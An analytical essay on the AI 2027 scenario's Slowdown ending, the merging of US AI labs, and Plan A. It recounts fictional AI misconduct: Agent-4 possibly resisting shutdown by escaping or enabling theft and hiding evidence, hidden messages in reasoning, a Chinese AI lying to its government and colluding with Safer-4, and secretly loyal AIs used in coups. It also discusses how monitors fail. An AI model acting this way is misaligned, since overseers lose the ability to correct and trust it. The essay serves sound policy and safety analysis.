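The episode makes one part of the scenario more believable, because senior officials were prepared to threaten a leading AI lab with the DPA. But Anthropic didn't give in even though the Pentagon wanted much less than a merger, which makes the smooth deal in November less believable. However, Hegseth mostly threatened penalties, while the scenario's President offers the executives a share of power. Other labs had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated. A president seeking a merger could likewise try to win over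 the most willing companies first.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim responded to the threat by warning that using the DPA against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it. Losing that support could endanger the law, because Congress has to keep renewing it.

### Using the new compute within weeks

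AI 2027 says little about how OpenBrain can absorb its rivals' compute within about a month, when China's merger takes a year.

In the scenario, mixed hardware slows DeepCent in early 2027, because chips that can't use Nvidia's software make the training code more complicated, slower and more likely to fail. An American merger could have the same trouble. Google trains its models on chips it designed itself, and OpenBrain could hardly reach half of the world's compute without drawing on companies like Google.

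In AI 2027, AI can do most of the engineering. If Agent-2 can mostly fix DeepCent's problem in about a month, OpenBrain's much better AI could plausibly do the same in November.

OpenBrain could divide tasks among its new datacenters, as China's merged labs do, so it doesn't need to turn them all into one giant computer. Its own sites share fiber-optic links that cost billions of dollars, and it couldn't connect the rivals' sites that well in a few weeks. But its main shortage is compute for experiments, many of which could run separately.

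Security is harder to speed up. A spy at OpenBrain goes undetected despite the clearance rules introduced in May, and in November many of the rivals' employees arrive at once. The rivals' datacenters also need protection against foreign governments, and every connection between sites gives an attacker another way in. After China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain closes most of its outside connections, but it has to keep the links between the datacenters that are training its models. The merger would add more links just when China has the most reason to attack them. Yet the scenario has extreme security measures in place by December, which is harder to believe than the engineering.

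Serving the rivals' customers would be another difficulty. In the 2026 scenario, only 13% of the world's AI compute is serving users when the treaty shuts down most AI compute. The governments try to protect that 13%, but AI companies still have to ration access and the economy is in disarray. A merger would take away less compute than the treaty does, but the government would have to decide which services to keep running.

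### Slowing down and getting alignment right

The government could merge the labs without slowing AI development, but the Slowdown ending requires both. Critics and the AI Futures Project itself have the most doubts about the slowdown. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on AI 2027* found only the Race ending realistic.

OpenBrain first has to catch Agent-4. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" in a footnote that nobody would catch it, because Agent-4 is already better than humans at the relevant work and the company may put little effort into checking. In that case the committee would have no evidence on which to base a vote.

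The committee then has to choose caution, and adding officials to it doesn't guarantee that it will. In the Anthropic dispute, the government wanted to remove limits that the company wanted to keep on its AI.

Next, Agent-4 has to accept its own shutdown. In AI 2027, it doesn't escape earlier because it expects to gain more by staying trusted and designing its successor, and because someone would eventually notice an escape. That reasoning no longer holds once OpenBrain turns against it. Commenting on the 2026 scenario, Kokotajlo admitted that it was a flaw in AI 2027's Slowdown ending that "Agent-4 just rolls over and dies". He thinks it would probably find some way to resist, perhaps by escaping the datacenter. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it can let the next Chinese theft succeed and hide the evidence, and China has a copy of it by the time the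 President orders the shutdown.

Finally, the replacement has to be safe. OpenBrain knows that Agent-4 is hostile, but in another footnote it still uses Agent-4's help to train the replacement, Safer-1, because humans can no longer keep up with the research on their own. As precautions, OpenBrain builds on Agent-2, removes the form of memory that humans can't read, and rewords Safer-1's written reasoning to disrupt hidden messages. It also has separate copies make, explain and carry out plans for large tasks.

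Researchers then develop the aligned Safer-2 from Safer-1 by January. They train many misaligned models, read their written reasoning to see where their goals depart from the Spec, and adjust the training until it produces the right goals. This is sensible if the written reasoning shows the AI's actual goals. But if some of the important reasoning isn't written down, the researchers could select a model whose bad goals they can't see.

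Lifland has conceded that humanity is luckier in this ending than it should be. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario isn't independent support for the good outcome either, because its author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team and gives that as part of the reason Elaris succeeds.

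## Whether merging the labs would be a good outcome

The AI Futures Project thinks the committee is right to slow down, but it doesn't recommend the Slowdown ending that follows. In notes attached to the story, it says it doesn't endorse many of the choices in either ending and that the Slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions." It regards that ending as its best guess at how humanity could muddle through, with luck, a lot of technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles."

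The notes add that many people, "most notably Anthropic and OpenAI," seem to be aiming for something like it. But a footnote suggests that most of them are arguably aiming for something closer to the Race ending, and think it will be fine because their AIs won't be misaligned. The team based this on private conversations with people at the leading companies, most of whom didn't expect to need a slowdown. By August 2026 Kokotajlo was a little more hopeful. He said on Lawfare's podcast that 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

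### Where the Slowdown ending leads

In April 2028, two months after the President decides to race China, OpenBrain has Safer-4, an AI vastly smarter than any human in every field. In July, China's AI secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI the rest. They hide this bargain in a public peace treaty. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while the Chinese AI lies to Beijing.

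Most people in the scenario end up doing very well. AI cures many diseases and ends poverty, and people who lose their jobs can live on a generous basic income. Around 2030, the AIs help protesters overthrow the Chinese Communist Party without bloodshed. Countries then join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under US control.

Other details are less attractive. OpenBrain's public version of Safer-4 has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. The AI advisers on people's phones try to answer honestly, "except on certain topics." The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system. Even the richest tycoons rank below the few people who control the AIs. The AI Futures Project's short summary puts these events under the heading "OpenBrain Committee takeover."

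A footnote to the Race ending makes a similar point using C. S. Lewis's term "Conditioners" for those who can shape all later generations however they please. The Conditioners are misaligned AIs in the Race ending and the Oversight Committee in the Slowdown ending. In the story, the merger helps prevent human extinction but also leaves an unelected group with power over everyone else.

### Would one lab be safer than several?

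The main safety argument for a merger is that a lab far ahead can stop to check its AI without losing the race. In the story, the merger helps OpenBrain in this way.

But the merger only gives the people in charge the option of being more cautious, and OpenBrain uses little of its new lead for safety. By the time it has Safer-4, AIs have written most of the tests and most of the safety case, the argument that the system is safe to use. The human researchers can't keep up, and they know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it is too late. Some beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-3 had already told the President that a deal with China would give everyone more time, and he chose to try to win outright.

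Merging the labs may also make the race with China worse. Hadshar and Davidson (2024) considered this problem in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a research note for the think tank Forethought. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of tasks, as a person can.) A larger American lead might persuade China that racing is pointless, or prompt it to speed up. In AI 2027, the merger frightens China enough that it considers war.

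Merging the labs would at least stop them from racing each other. This hardly matters in AI 2027, because OpenBrain's American rivals are months behind and everyone who wants to hurry cites the Chinese lab DeepCent as the reason. It would matter more if several US labs were nearly level. Each extra lab also adds another chance that someone builds a dangerous AI, so one careful lab could be safer than six of mixed quality. However, the government would have to pick a careful lab, and in the story it picks OpenBrain, whose AI has just been caught lying.

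Security involves a similar tradeoff. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be easier to protect because it gives attackers fewer targets, but a successful attack on it would do more damage. The AI Futures Project applies this reasoning to DeepCent, whose guarded site is also a single point of failure. DeepCent is slowed down because it has to work more cautiously and add internal checks. A merged OpenBrain would have a milder version of this problem, since its datacenters are in many places but one organization runs them all.

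A merger could also make mistakes harder to catch. The AI Futures Project thinks the outside researchers who join OpenBrain reduce groupthink, and that it helps that they come from many schools of thought. The rivals' staff could add to that variety, but everyone would answer to the same committee, and no other American lab would have a comparable AI to test OpenBrain's against. In the team's 2026 scenario, the President has two companies' AIs test each other, which wouldn't have been possible after a merger.

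Hadshar and Davidson also worry that a single project would limit innovation. If so, combining the labs' compute might produce a smaller lead than the AI Futures Project imagines. Someone who mainly wants AI to develop more slowly might count that as a benefit.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralizing is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. It says that working to make either arrangement go well would be more useful than trying to make a merger more likely. The note was published in December 2024, four months before AI 2027, so it is about mergers in general. It also assumes no particular emergency, whereas OpenBrain merges with its rivals just after discovering that its best AI was working against it. The safety benefits of a merger are probably largest at that point, but the danger from concentrated power is no smaller.

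### How someone could seize power

The democratic argument for bringing the government in is that nobody elected OpenBrain's CEO. The AI Futures Project takes this argument seriously but points out that a president planning to seize power would use it too. In a footnote, it imagines him telling himself that an unaccountable company shouldn't have so much power, and that he will start with an executive order and work out a long-term solution later. An executive with the same ambition tells himself that he has to act before the President secures the AIs' personal loyalty.

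A would-be dictator first needs control of the AIs. The AI Futures Project describes two ways to get it and refers readers to a Forethought report on AI-enabled coups.

One risk is secret loyalty, which tempts a few committee members in AI 2027. Some executives and security staff could make one AI secretly loyal to them, then have it build its successor with the same loyalty. After a few generations, the company, the government and the army would all depend on AIs that work for the plotters.

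The President could also use his formal rank openly, by arguing that military AIs should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. If developers trained those AIs mainly to follow orders, and only half-heartedly to follow the law, the AIs might help with anything that wasn't flagrantly illegal. A CEO could use his rank to create secret loyalties in the next generation of AIs, and the AI Futures Project thinks this probably wouldn't break the law.

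Whoever controls the AIs can then take control of the country. Today a coup can fail because soldiers refuse to take part, but their refusal would no longer stop it once robots and drones are stronger than the human army. A leader could also take power more quietly, through politics, by replacing subordinates with loyal AIs, getting superhuman campaign advice, and arranging for his opponents' AIs to give them subtly bad advice. Elections might continue, with the AIs faking the results or manipulating public opinion so well that they don't need to. The new ruler would be very hard to remove, because he wouldn't depend on human allies who might turn on him.

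### Would the committee's rules stop this?

The committee's shared logs and joint control of the Spec should stop any one member from openly taking charge. Secret loyalties are harder to prevent, because the plotters wouldn't ask for approval. The rules help mainly because humans can no longer do the research needed to plant one themselves. They would need an AI's help, and the Spec tells AIs to refuse. But this protection works only if the AIs follow the Spec and the people who keep the logs aren't part of the plot. The AI Futures Project considers security staff among the most likely plotters.

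The protection also probably gets weaker with time. Humans can read the reasoning of Safer-1 and Safer-2, but they have to rely on Safer-2 to tell them what the more advanced Safer-3 is thinking. By February 2028, OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Safer-3 at 75 times human speed, which is as much thinking as 30 million people could do. The committee members need AI assistants to make sense of logs on that scale, and the logs are useless if those assistants share the hidden loyalty.

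The rules also wouldn't stop a majority that managed to get rid of the other members. The AI Futures Project lists some broader safeguards. Developers could train AIs to follow the law instead of particular people, and test military AIs thoroughly to make sure they won't assist a coup. In a real constitutional crisis, the AIs could leave the matter to the human military. The project's most useful idea may be to share powerful AI with many groups, so that no faction has much better advice than the others. The committee does this for the two parties in the 2028 election, but it does so by choice and could stop.

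### Two futures for the committee

In March 2028, members of the committee start asking whether the AIs should serve all humans, only Americans, or the members themselves in equal shares. They also wonder whether anything should restrain the committee. They mostly avoid answering because they have more urgent things to do.

The AI Futures Project doesn't think this can last. Cheap, capable AI would help ordinary people work out who really runs the country, and they would demand that the committee give up its power. The committee could hide the truth by letting the public use only dishonest AIs, but the AI Futures Project would consider that subverting democracy. Eventually the committee has to give up its power or keep it permanently. The AI Futures Project considers both outcomes plausible and doesn't estimate how likely either is.

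The committee could begin to give up power if its members disagreed. Some may sincerely want power to be widely shared, and they could go to Congress or the press if they learned that others were plotting. Congress would be helpless if every AI in the government and the army opposed it, but if the committee is split, neither side can use the AIs against the other, and Congress regains real influence. Some committee members might then switch sides to avoid defending dictatorship in public. Once Congress shares control, its members are more likely than a small committee to include people who care about outsiders. They could also delay any further power grab until the next election, and control could eventually return to the public.

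Ambition could lead some members to seek permanent rule, since some powerful people have no moral objection to it. They could purge or outvote the members who object, or placate them with small concessions. Members who broke the law on their way up might also seek permanent rule out of fear that, in a more open society, superintelligent investigators would find out. Seizing power would also be easier than it has ever been. The AI could find a plan that is very unlikely to fail and might not require violence or even an end to elections.

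The story's happy ending contains some evidence that democracy survives and some that it doesn't. The committee keeps the 2028 election mostly fair, partly from idealism and partly because its members fear whistleblowers. But it also lets the public version of Safer-4 carry secret instructions, and a public that gets honest advice "except on certain topics" may never learn enough to demand its power back. The AI Futures Project suspects that the members would settle the matter among themselves in 2028, and that outsiders might still not know the result by 2030.

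The merger could raise or lower the risk of a small group seizing power. It puts the heads of rival companies on the committee, and people who distrust each other are less likely to plot together. If OpenBrain had stayed far ahead without a merger, an even smaller group would have controlled superintelligence. The case against merging is strongest when the labs are nearly level, because several companies would then have powerful AIs of their own, and a merger would remove that limit on any one group's power.

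### What the authors recommend instead

AI 2027 only hints at the policies its authors favor, by linking to an op-ed in *Time* on transparency at AI companies. AI Futures Project set out its recommendations in full in July 2026, in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Unlike AI 2027, this scenario is a recommendation. In it, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he ranks concentration of power second among the dangers of superintelligence, behind loss of control and ahead of a third world war. He wants more leading AI companies, spread across several countries. He argues that even many companies, if all in one country, are "a monopoly waiting to happen," because its government could nationalize them. He describes this outcome, which is close to what happens in the Slowdown ending, as something to prevent.

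In the plan described in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek stay separate and continue to train their own models, but in datacenters that both governments can inspect. The governments set a limit on how capable the models can be and raise it together. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, which would leave a cheater too little compute to build superintelligence for over a decade.

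The companies also have to publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should reveal "everything but the model weights." This would help weaker companies catch up and let outsiders look for secret loyalties. It would also make it easier to check how the government uses AI, which a merger makes harder. Kokotajlo asks how the Supreme Court could judge whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally if it didn't know what the AIs were doing or how they were trained. The Slowdown ending gives committee members this kind of information about one another, while Plan A makes much of it public.

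*Plan A* compares its proposal with several alternatives. In Plan C, the US slows down by a few months but is careful to stay ahead of China. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), describes this as roughly the AI 2027 scenario "with a bit more awareness." In Plan B, the US also holds China back, for example with sabotage, so AI 2027's cyberattacks on DeepCent would fit there. The AI Futures Project prefers a deal to either plan.

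### Would Plan A really spread power?

Spreading AI across companies and countries carries a safety risk. It means building many more datacenters, which could make a new race much faster if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that 100 times as much compute would make research about ten times as fast. Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought note, calls this extra compute "dry tinder." Plan A would address this by making the new datacenters easy to destroy, so that each side could wreck the other's if the deal failed.

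Some critics think the plan would concentrate power anyway. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls its actual proposals "profoundly authoritarian." The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments could read almost everything people do with AI, because the plan guarantees privacy for only a small share of the world's compute. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that customers' conversations would be as private as they are now. A Plan A co-author replied to the post that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D.

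The post also criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes between governments, which "bargain and threaten" until they agree. A commenter objected more generally that whatever plan governments and companies adopt, they could agree among themselves on a version that leaves them more power. The Oversight Committee has the same weakness, and far fewer members would need to agree.

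Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was more sympathetic. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, Buterin says he is uncomfortable with the idea that "the good outcome is the one where our guys have controlling global dominance." He was talking about AI companies and intellectuals, but the description fits the Slowdown ending. He likes that Plan A would let any of a few powers shut down most of the world's AI, including its own. He considers that safer than letting a few powers cut off their enemies while exempting themselves. A merged American lab that stayed ahead could do that.

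A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the objection most relevant to a merger: Plan A considers many policies, but not the US government simply taking over the AI companies. The reader argued that voters dislike the companies and that a takeover would be an easy promise to understand in an election about AI. The reader also doubted that a government convinced of superintelligence's dangers would leave it in private hands. If that's right, the fear that makes a deal with China possible would also make nationalization more likely, and Plan A would need a way to keep the American labs separate during the years when Washington had the most reason to merge them.
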